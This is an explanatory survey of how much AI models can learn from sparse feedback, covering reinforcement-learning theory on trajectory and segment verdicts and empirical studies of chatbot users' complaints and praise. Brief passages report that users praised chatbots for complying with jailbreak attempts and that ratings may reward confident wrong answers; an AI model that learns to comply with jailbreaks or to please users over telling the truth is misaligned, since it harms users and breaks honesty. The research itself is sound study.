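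In pretraining, every token supplies an answer to learn from. Ord estimates that each token carries no more than 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of the process, once the model can guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, the model writes an entire attempt before it gets one verdict of success or failure, which carries at most one bit. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so it received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes a million tokens to complete a task receives less than one bit per million. Ord concludes that the shift to this kind of training cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

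User ratings look just as bad by this measure. A 500-word reply is about 650 tokens. If 1 per cent of replies get a rating and each rating carries 0.12 bits, the assistant writes around 550,000 tokens for every bit. But it would have written those replies for its users anyway. Ord's comparison is about the amount of computing required, but ratings are the scarce resource for a deployed assistant, so the sample sizes calculated earlier matter more than the number of tokens.

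Ord notes that the count is only an upper limit on what a model could learn. Graded scores could supply more than one bit per attempt, and some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a program succeeded at its task is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely is. He explains the successes of reinforcement learning by saying that it makes models very skilled at the tasks they train on but adds little breadth.

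Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replied in July 2026 that the arithmetic is right but predicts the wrong results. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and large gains can appear within ten. He also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies far more bits than a verdict on each attempt but usually works less well. He thinks this is because most of those bits concern incidental details, such as which of two equivalent phrases came next, while a verdict of success or failure is entirely about the goal.

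His other point is that a pretrained model needs only a small change. In the example of the 1,024 behaviours, if pretraining has already made all but four implausible, finding the right one takes two bits instead of ten, and with 30 per cent errors the minimum falls from 84 ratings to about 17. Learning a language takes an enormous number of bits, which is why models learn English in pretraining and not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

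Experiments support the claim about small changes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes training a model with eight billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Training only an add-on of about three million parameters, with the original parameters unchanged, worked as well as training the entire model.

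In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised the score to only 83 per cent. They suspect that imitation wastes the limited space on irrelevant details of the solutions, which is close to Millidge's argument. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

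The 26 bytes are the size of the stored change, but producing it took 90,000 verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In a second experiment by Morris and colleagues, with harder training problems, the same model started at 88.2 per cent on the school problems and finished at 91.8. Llama models, from a different developer, responded much less to tiny updates, and the researchers mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tasks were mathematical, and a computer checked each answer against the correct one, so the verdicts had none of the noise that users add.

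Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out that the information in a success-or-failure verdict depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" and chooses at random from 100,000 tokens. If training reveals that the right token is "blue", the model gets almost 17 bits of information. If training reveals only whether the guess was right, the model gets about 0.0002 bits per guess on average, because nearly every guess is wrong. Pretraining raises the pass rate enough for verdicts to be informative. Patel adds that the useful range of pass rates is narrower than it looks, because each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model that starts from nothing spends most of its training failing almost every time.

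User verdicts carry little information on average when the assistant's pass rate is very high or very low. A good assistant satisfies most people, so at a dislike rate of 5 per cent the average verdict carries only 0.29 bits. If the assistant always gets a question wrong, every user may complain, but complaints after the first few add nothing because the assistant never produces a better answer for users to approve. A single written correction is then more useful than any number of thumbs-downs.

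Ord and Millidge disagree less than they first appear to. Both expect reinforcement learning to bring large gains on the tasks it trains on and little improvement elsewhere, and Millidge agrees that the shortage of bits is real when a model has a lot to learn. The experiments favour Millidge's narrower claim that a few accurate verdicts can redirect a pretrained model.

Millidge acknowledges, however, that his argument assumes a correctly specified reward, one that measures exactly what the developers want. A mathematics checker comes close to that, but user displeasure doesn't. A thumbs-down measures whether the user was pleased, and a user may be pleased by a confident wrong answer or annoyed by a true one. If users consistently prefer the confident wrong answer, the small push that could improve a pretrained model may just as easily make it worse.

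## How does a learner find out what a complaint was about?

Credit assignment is the task of working out which of an assistant's choices caused a complaint. A single verdict can't identify that choice, so the learner has to compare many attempts that differ in their choices and see which choices tend to go with approval. How many attempts this takes depends mostly on how the choices combine to affect the user's verdict.

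Suppose that the assistant makes the ten yes-or-no choices about pension answers, such as whether to put the date first, at random, and that each right choice raises the chance of approval by a tenth. An answer with six right choices then pleases the user six times in ten. For any one choice, the other nine average out, so users approve 55 per cent of the answers that have it right and 45 per cent of those that have it wrong. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that difference takes 400 ratings for each option, or 800 in all. The developer can sort the same 800 answers by each of the other nine choices, so those need no extra attempts. A learner that adopts the better-scoring option for each choice will get all ten right about 98 times in 100.

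Suppose the user is pleased only when all ten two-way choices are right. A random answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the first approval takes 1,024 attempts on average, or about half as many if the assistant never repeats a combination. Until then every answer gets the same complaint, so the assistant can't learn where the user wants the date by comparing answers that put it in different places.

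| Number of choices | Attempts that show every choice's effect, if each adds an equal share | Average attempts before the first approval, if all must be right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3,200 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 7,200 | about 1 billion |

With ten choices, the two cases look similar only when the verdicts are accurate. If three in ten verdicts are reversed, the first kind of learner needs about 5,000 attempts instead of 800, and the second kind gets about 440 false approvals for every true one.

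The user puts the same effort into both cases, reading the whole answer and giving one honest verdict. The user usually approves an answer with nine right choices in the first case, but rejects it in the second, just as they would reject an answer with none. Taking more care wouldn't change that unless the user also said more than yes or no.

### Solving for the steps

Theorists describe a task as a series of $H$ steps, where $H is called the horizon. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, and outcome feedback is a single verdict on the whole trajectory, with no scores for the separate steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies the easiest version of the problem. It assumes that each action in each situation has a fixed average score, that the judge reports the sum of the scores, and that the learner has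 a log of what it did.

The learner can then solve for the scores as in school algebra. Suppose that an attempt with a web search and a summary gets 0.7, one with a search and a table gets 0.5, and one with a summary and a table gets 0.6. The search must be worth 0.3, the summary 0.4 and the table 0.2. Real scores vary from one attempt to the next, so Efroni and colleagues use least squares, which finds the scores that fit all the totals best:

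$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \left[\sum_k (d_k \cdot r - V_k)^2 + \lambda \lVert r\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $d_k$ counts how often each action occurred in each situation during attempt $k$, and $V_k$ is the total the judge gave that attempt. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the estimates small where there is little data.

A log of the situations and actions that led to a complaint makes it much easier for a learner to find out what the complaint was about. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) proves that when a learner sees only the total reward, without this log, the difficulty of learning must grow exponentially with the horizon. Developers of assistants usually have the log, since they can store the conversation.

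If an assistant always searches and summarises together, its log can be used to estimate only the combined value of the two actions. To estimate them separately, the learner has to vary its behaviour. One method adds a bonus to policies whose value is still uncertain, but finding the best policy by that measure takes too much computing. Efroni and colleagues instead add random noise to the estimated scores, with more noise where data are thin, and let the learner plan as if the noisy scores were true. The learner then tries uncertain actions when the noise happens to favour them.

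Their guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over $K$ attempts. When the learner also has to find out how its actions change the situation, regret grows no faster than about

$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible situations and $A$ the number of actions, with $H$ no larger than $S$ times $A$. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many attempts bring only ten times the regret, and the average shortfall per attempt drops to a tenth. But $S$ is astronomically large for a conversation, where every different text is a different situation, so the bound says nothing useful about an assistant that treats each one separately.

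Efroni and colleagues point out that if good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of attempts the plain policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

It is a strong assumption that a user judges an assistant's long task by adding up scores for each step. The user has to let a good summary make up for a bad search, penalize a blunder equally after nine good steps or nine bad ones, and keep the same standards from one attempt to the next. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) relaxes the last condition by letting the scores change between attempts. Regret still grows with $\sqrt{K}$, but it now measures the shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight, and that policy may not be very good for a user who keeps changing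 their mind.

Asking the user to score every step would avoid the algebra, but Efroni and colleagues warn that it could spoil the data, because people asked more and more questions may lose patience and rate the product lower.

### When the judge only says yes or no

Few users would give a numerical total either. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, cut the signal down to one yes or no per attempt. They assume that the designer has a list of features that describe a trajectory, and that the chance of approval follows a logistic curve:

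$$P(\text{approval}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features of trajectory $\tau$, and $w$ holds their unknown weights. After every attempt, the algorithm refits the weights to all the verdicts so far. It then chooses the policy that maximizes predicted approval plus a bonus for unfamiliar features and rarely tried actions. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of attempts.

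The bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. The constant is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance of approval. The fraction is 4 when users approve half of the attempts, 21 when they approve 95 per cent, and 101 when they approve 99 per cent. It grows because the chance of approval hardly changes when a step gets better or worse if the verdict is already nearly certain.

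The designer has to know beforehand what users might care about. If the list includes length and dates but not tone, the theorem doesn't cover a user who objects to the tone. The best policy may also depend on how the attempt has gone so far, since a risky move can make sense after a serious mistake. This makes planning difficult, and Chatterji and colleagues guarantee efficient computation only if each feature is a sum over the steps and the learner can reach all of the features.

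The difficulty remains with star ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) replaced yes-or-no feedback with ratings on several levels. They got the same square-root growth for a learner that already knows how its actions change the situation, but their constants still grow exponentially with the size of the weights. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical margin of error with a simpler one without those constants.

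More frequent verdicts help much more. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each attempt into $m$ equal segments and had the judge give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each. Their regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the most that one step can add to the score or take away from it. For a task of 20 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is about 148 with one verdict at the end and 2.7 with a verdict after every four steps. The bound also grows with the square root of $m$, but that takes back only a little of the gain. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size on the hardest tasks.

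The logistic curve explains the difference. If all 20 steps go well, the user approves 99.995 per cent of the time, and one bad step lowers this to 99.988 per cent, too small a drop to notice. In a segment of four steps, one bad step lowers approval from 88 to 73 per cent. Numerical scores don't flatten out like this, and Du and colleagues found that dividing the task hardly helps when the judge reports the sum of the step scores.

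Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to tasks with too many situations to list, which they describe with a fixed number of features. Letting the algorithm choose where to divide each attempt brought no substantial benefit in their analysis, and equal segments had the best guarantee. If the user tolerates the interruptions, an assistant could therefore ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at regular intervals without first working out where the interesting parts of the task begin.

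### A general bound and a two-step trap

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when a flexible model, such as a neural network, has to represent the scores. Their learner gets only totals, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of attempts on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

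apart from logarithms. A task twice as long may take eight times as many attempts, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many. This is only about $H$ times worse than a comparable guarantee for a learner that sees a score for every step.

The quantity $d$ measures how flexible the model is. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true score of every step, the total still to come, and the results of the algorithm's intermediate calculations. The model must therefore be able to represent what the user wants at every step. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small when different policies lead to much the same situations. For example, an assistant that books trips deals with the same airlines and hotels whichever policy it follows, so it can learn something about other policies from its experience with one.

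The algorithm searches for a policy and a set of step scores together, and favours the most optimistic combination that fits the data. It tests a policy by following it for one step and then switching to a fixed routine, then following it for two steps before switching, and so on to the end. Attempts that finish with the same routine are easier to compare.

A more obvious method is to fit the step scores first and then plan with them. Chen and colleagues use a task with two steps to show that this can fail forever. The first step is really worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 if the learner takes action A and 0.19 if it takes action B. Under a rival explanation, the first step is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. Both explanations give a total of 0.39 for B, so taking B can't show which is right. A learner that has settled on the rival explanation keeps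 taking B because it rates B higher, and it never sees the 0.40 that A would have earned. It loses only 0.01 per attempt, but refitting the scores after each attempt never corrects the error.

Chen and colleagues also built a two-step task that defeats every method. The learner has to find a hidden direction $v$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. It guesses a direction $a$, and the product $a \cdot v$ is larger the closer the guess. The two steps have these average scores:

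$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + a \cdot v + \max(0,\; a \cdot v - b)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a \cdot v\right]$$

The first score rises as a guess gets closer to the right one and falls as it gets farther away. The second drops by exactly as much as the first rises, so only the last term of $r_1$ changes the total. Because $b$ is so high, that term is zero for every available guess except the right one, and the total is two thirds for all the others. A learner that sees both scores needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. One that sees only the total has to try the directions one after another, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. With 100 dimensions, there can be more than 600 million directions.

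This doesn't contradict the general bound. Every guess leads to a situation of its own, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponentially large as well.

A traveller might want a hotel that is both cheap and near the station. If the price rises just enough with each street closer to cancel the benefit, the traveller will be equally satisfied with every hotel except one unusual bargain. Overall verdicts would not guide an AI assistant towards the bargain, because they would be the same for all the other hotels. Separate reactions to location and price would.

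### What logs can teach

Developers often have to train the learner on old conversations and can't collect new ones, so what it can find out depends on what the log covers. If an assistant made ten two-way choices at random, about half of the logged answers would have any given choice right, but only about one in 1,024 would have all ten right. The log would therefore contain plenty of evidence about each choice but very little about the best combination.

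For scores that add up, covering the steps is enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, fit step scores to logged totals by least squares and bound the error in the predicted total of any policy by roughly

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules that the learner considers. $C_{sa}$ measures how much more often the policy takes some step than that step appears in the log. For the best policy in the ten-choice example, it is 2. The corresponding figure for whole trajectories is 1,024, and it would be about a billion with thirty choices. Jia and colleagues conclude that verdicts on the outcome are not fundamentally worse than labels on every step, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

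Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many more logged attempts a learner needs when step scores are missing. Their algorithm cannot check an attractive guess, so it pessimistically judges each policy by an unfavourable explanation that still fits the log. With step scores between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of $H^4 C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ logged attempts, and no algorithm can do better than $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. The best known limit for logs with a score for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the missing scores increase the number of attempts needed by a factor of $H$.

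Ren and Xie's hardest case is a fixed chain of steps with two actions at each, much like the pension choices. If the permitted error is a fixed share of the highest possible total, $\varepsilon$ grows with $H$ and the requirement becomes proportional to $H^2$. The first column of attempts in the table above grows in the same way, ninefold from ten choices to thirty. Ren and Xie also show that the learner does not need numerical totals. If people only say which of two trajectories they prefer, the requirement grows with the horizon in the same way, though with larger constants.

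In their "all-success" task, they changed the judgement so that an attempt counts only if every step succeeds. Although the log still covers every step well, any learner needs on the order of $2^H$ logged attempts for a task of $H$ steps. By their formula, keeping the expected shortfall below one eighth takes more than 256 attempts for ten steps and more than 268 million for thirty.

Between these extremes, Ren and Xie measure how much information about the steps is missing from the verdict. Their first coefficient, $\kappa$, compares two rival accounts of which steps are good. It is the difference between the accounts' step scores divided by the difference between the verdicts they predict. In the ten-choice example, if the learner knows that one option in each pair is right but not which, $\kappa$ is 1 when the verdict is the sum of the step scores. When all ten choices must be right, $\kappa$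 is 5,120, because two rival accounts predict the same complaint for nearly every logged answer. A second coefficient measures how much information is lost when the learner plans ahead. If both coefficients are moderate and the rule for combining steps has a suitable form, the learner needs only a manageable number of logged attempts.

The learner has to know in advance how the quality of each part determines the overall rating. A developer can know that a mathematical proof fails if any step fails, but nobody can write down how a user weighs a slow search, a good summary and a wrong postcode to arrive at a thumbs-down, and another user will weigh them differently.

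### Early mistakes and near misses

The first steps of a long task may be especially hard to judge. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which every later step blurs the difference between a good start and a bad one, as when an assistant recovers from a poor search or ruins the results of a good one. The information the outcome carries about an early step then shrinks by a constant factor with each step in between. In Emadi's example, a factory with 10,000 test pieces can trace faults back about 47 steps if each step preserves 85 per cent of the signal. By the same formula, a million test pieces would extend this only to about 75 steps.

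Repeating the task from the same starting point has limited benefit because the attempts resemble each other. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand attempts give no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi recommends checks during the task, evenly spaced if every step blurs the signal equally, and finds that the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the task's length. According to Emadi, these processes don't meet the conditions of Jia and colleagues, because the log's coverage gets exponentially worse as the processes get longer.

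Some of the lost information doesn't matter at first. If the task is almost as likely to succeed after a bad search as after a good one, the bad search does the user little harm. The information starts to matter when the later steps become reliable enough that a good search makes success noticeably more likely.

The exponential results also describe learners that start far from success. Suppose a pretrained assistant gets each of the ten choices right nine times out of ten. A user who approves an answer only when all ten are right would still approve 35 per cent of answers. The approval rate is 39 per cent when the date is in the right place and zero when it isn't, a difference much easier to detect than the gap between 55 and 45 per cent. With thirty choices, the user would still approve about one answer in 24. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step process that gets each step right 99 per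 cent of the time and succeeds completely in 37 per cent of attempts. A learner that adds up step scores would give that process 99 out of 100, leaving little room for the score to improve.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the all-or-nothing view to reward models that score single steps of an AI system's reasoning. Its method learns these scores from verdicts on whole solutions and attributes a failure mainly to the weakest step. It beats other methods that use only such verdicts, but does worse than models trained on people's labels for each step. Verdicts on whole solutions may contain enough information in principle, as Jia and colleagues argue, but the available methods don't yet extract all of it.

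A learner can in principle manage with a single verdict on a whole task if good steps make up for bad ones and it has tried every useful step often enough. Much of a holiday plan is like this, since a pleasant hotel and a well-chosen museum each improve the trip. Advice about medicines is often different. A log may contain thousands of well-rated answers that recommend one medicine and thousands that recommend another, but none that recommend both. A learner that adds up the scores would predict high ratings for the combination, even if the two medicines are dangerous together.

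## How do chatbot users show dissatisfaction, and how reliable are the signs?

The learners in those proofs are judged on every attempt, but most replies from a deployed chatbot are never rated, so developers have to look for signs of displeasure in the buttons people press, what they type next and when they stop typing. Nearly all of these signs can also have causes other than dissatisfaction.

### What each sign can mean

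*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' written reactions into five categories. The only positive category is praise or thanks. The four negative categories are repeating or rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification.

"That's wrong" is the plainest typed complaint, but the user may be mistaken. A pensioner who remembers last year's rate, for example, may reject the correct figure. A correction can serve as a training target, but it may have little to do with the quality of the reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The recipe may have been excellent, and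 most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan one. The researchers used a language model to classify real complaints, and only 47.9 per cent were classed as calling for a change that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human checker agreed with 86 per cent of the classifications in a sample. About half of the complaints could therefore help a chatbot serve the person who made them but mislead it about what other users want.

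Someone who rephrases a request may have got a useless answer, or may have noticed that the request was vague. Asking for clarification is an even weaker sign of dissatisfaction. A student who asks why a step in a proof works, for example, may be enjoying the lesson. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues placed requests for clarification between praise and complaint because they suggest that the reply was heading in the right direction.

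A thumbs-down needs no interpretation of words, but like the pensioner's "no, that's not it", it comes without a reason.

Leaving is the hardest sign to read, since people leave both when they have what they came for and when they have given up. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding out why AI agents fail, lists an abrupt exit among its high-confidence signs, along with the thumbs-down. Its detector gives each sign a weight of 1, 0.8 or 0.5, multiplies the weight by its confidence that the sign is present, and keeps only the largest product. A session goes on to further analysis if that product is at least 0.7 or if the session contains any high-confidence sign. Signs with a weight of 0.5 therefore can't trigger the analysis, however many a session contains, while an abrupt exit always triggers it, even if the user left satisfied.

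### How many people use the buttons?

Writers on chatbots often put the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1 to 3 per cent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat the figure in *DRIFT*, a paper about training on dissatisfaction, and cite a May 2024 guide by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, which sells software for analysing chatbot use. Miguelañez, in *Feedback Collection UX*, a post on another vendor's blog, gives the same range but applies it to interactions, which is a very different quantity. Someone who rates one reply in a hundred counts fully as a user who gives feedback, but only 1 per cent of their interactions have a rating. The figure looks more like a vendors' rule of thumb than a finding, because Wang and colleagues report no measurement of their own and sources use the same range for two different quantities.

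The share of users who ever rate a response is probably much higher than 3 per cent. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Judging by its percentages, about 400 of them had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button at some point. Of those, 92 said they did so most times they used ChatGPT, and 23 said every time. People who fill in surveys are probably more willing than average to give ratings, and they may overstate how often they do it. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with 97 per cent of users never rating anything.

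The best measurement for interactions is at or below the bottom of the range. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. They randomly selected 372 people who had made more than ten requests. Across about 6,300 conversations, these people gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 0.6 per cent of turns, in 2 per cent of conversations. Cobot's users in LambdaMOO reacted much more often, to about one action in twenty.

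Nam and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the sentiment of every message the same developers sent after a reply. It marked about 7 per cent of all messages as negative and 1 per cent as positive, so it detected reactions more than thirteen times as often as the developers used the feedback buttons. At first it mistook pasted error messages for anger because they contained words such as "failed" and "fatal", so the researchers added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted log. When two of the researchers checked 50 messages in each category, they agreed with 85 per cent of the model's negative labels and 69 per cent of its positive ones.

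Developers who sent more negative messages in the first weeks were less likely to use the assistant again in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, so it is unclear whether negative moods matter to the product.

### What the conversation logs contain

Most of the evidence about typed complaints comes from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers keep their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected on a site where people try out and compare models, so it contains more short tests and odd requests.

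For their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 reactions in 77 of them:

| Type of reaction | Number |
|---|---:|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 |
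| Praises or thanks | 9 |

Complaints outnumbered praise by ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say this is because users may get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing by giving thanks. Only 13 of the 92 negative reactions were purely evaluative, such as "that's wrong" with no further detail.

Finding these reactions automatically was harder. The language model Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were real reactions, a precision of 43 per cent. Its recall, the share of all real reactions that it found, was 58 per cent. Some of its mistakes were debatable. In one conversation, a chatbot explained how it worked and the user asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question.

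In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat on a much larger scale. They counted 13,582 dissatisfied and 5,447 satisfied conversations among 148,715, or 9.1 and 3.7 per cent. *DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, gives a total of 88,920 conversations for the resulting dataset, with 12 per cent labelled as showing dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. In both sets of figures, dissatisfaction is well over twice as common as satisfaction.

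GPT-4, not the users, assigned these labels, using nine descriptions of dissatisfaction and nine of satisfaction that other researchers had derived from conversations with thumb ratings. Half of the dissatisfaction was requests to revise a reply or repeated questions. Complaints about factual errors made up 19 per cent, and open annoyance only 10 per cent. A user who asks for a second draft of a letter can therefore count as dissatisfied, even though some users plan on two drafts from the start.

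Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's dissatisfaction labels with those of expert annotators on 50 conversations. The experts agreed with 83 per cent of the messages GPT-4 flagged (its precision), but GPT-4 found only 48 per cent of the messages they had labelled as dissatisfied (its recall). The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on dissatisfaction was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-4's agreement with their final labels was 0.50. GPT-4's precision may be lower in the full dataset. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 17 per cent of messages in the 50 conversations, compared with only 4 per cent in the full dataset. The 50 conversations evidently contained many more complaints than usual, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags when real complaints are rarer.

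In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled by hand every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS, messages with feedback | WildChat, messages with feedback |
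|---|---:|---:|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS column overstates how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, and feedback was even more common in those.

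People found feedback almost everywhere in WildChat, while GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about one conversation in ten. GPT-4 misses about half of the cases, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit feedback, reasoning that the first plot didn't fully meet the request. But the user could just as well be moving to the next step of a task that is going fine. Satisfied users also tend to leave, so those still typing at the fifth message are more likely to want something they haven't received. Nam and colleagues saw the same pattern at Google, where conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four.

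Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as a detector, using an improved prompt that included examples. On the fully labelled conversations, it had a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 36 per cent. A program that flagged every message would have done better on both measures, because about two thirds of the messages in that test contained feedback. When the model also had to tell complaints from praise, only 30 per cent of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. The paper's two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but in both sets the model missed many reactions and raised many false alarms. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

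An older experiment suggests that some tests make detection look easier than it is. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), researchers trained a program to recognise whether a user was satisfied. Also showing it the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75 to 95 per cent on the dataset it had trained on. On conversations from a deployed chatbot, whose users didn't always have to write feedback after a bad reply, including the next message raised a similar score only from 65 to 71. Part of the difference arose because the program had never trained on those conversations, but users who don't have to describe what went wrong also leave fewer signs of dissatisfaction.

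### Praise for the wrong things

Praise can be misleading too. In each collection, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests whose replies had drawn praise with 1,000 whose replies had drawn complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, an automatic toxicity rater scored the requests with praised replies as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

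In LMSYS, the praised requests were also the least specific and least demanding of the three groups. Many were attempts at jailbreaking, which means talking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Users wrote encouraging replies to get the chatbot to go further, much as the people who taught Sophie to bake used praise to tell it what to pick up next. A program that rewards whatever precedes praise would reinforce the chatbot's compliance with these attempts. In WildChat, the praised requests were of slightly higher quality than average, perhaps because people thanked the chatbot for handling a difficult and clearly described task.

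Liu and colleagues used their automatic detector to find these reactions. In the fully labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise were praise. With so many wrong cases in each group, the real differences could be larger than the measured ones, or the measured differences could partly reflect the kinds of message the detector mislabels. The examples the researchers read are stronger evidence than the small difference in average toxicity.

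Refusals explain few of the complaints. Most people who complained had received an answer and didn't like it. Refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of replies in LMSYS and under 1 per cent in WildChat, and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

The ratio of praise to complaints also varies greatly between studies. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues applied automatic classifiers to a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. They found that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

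| Source | Labelled by | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, LMSYS | A researcher | 10 negative to 1 positive |
| Nam and colleagues, Google developers | Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 7 negative to 1 positive |
| Shi and colleagues, WildChat | GPT-4 | 2.5 negative to 1 positive |
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | Automatic classifier | More than 4 positive to 1 negative |

Better models and different users may explain some of this. The kind of task also matters, since the ChatGPT ratio was seven to one for conversations about self-expression and much lower for technical help. But the studies also used different rules to separate complaints from ordinary follow-ups, and a count of dissatisfied users means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. Comparisons that use a single rule are safer. For example, the ChatGPT paper, as quoted in National Review, reports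 that requests for information or advice were rated higher than requests to produce something, both by the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

### Checking detectors against the users themselves

In most of these checks, other people decided what the user had felt. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that left them dissatisfied. The English part contains 107 conversations with 824 user messages. The detectors had to pick out the 147 messages (17.8 per cent) that came straight after a marked reply.

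Each detector ranked the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues scored each ranking by its average precision. Precision is the share of messages down to a given point in the list that are dissatisfied, and they averaged it from the top of the list to the last dissatisfied message. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 17.8.

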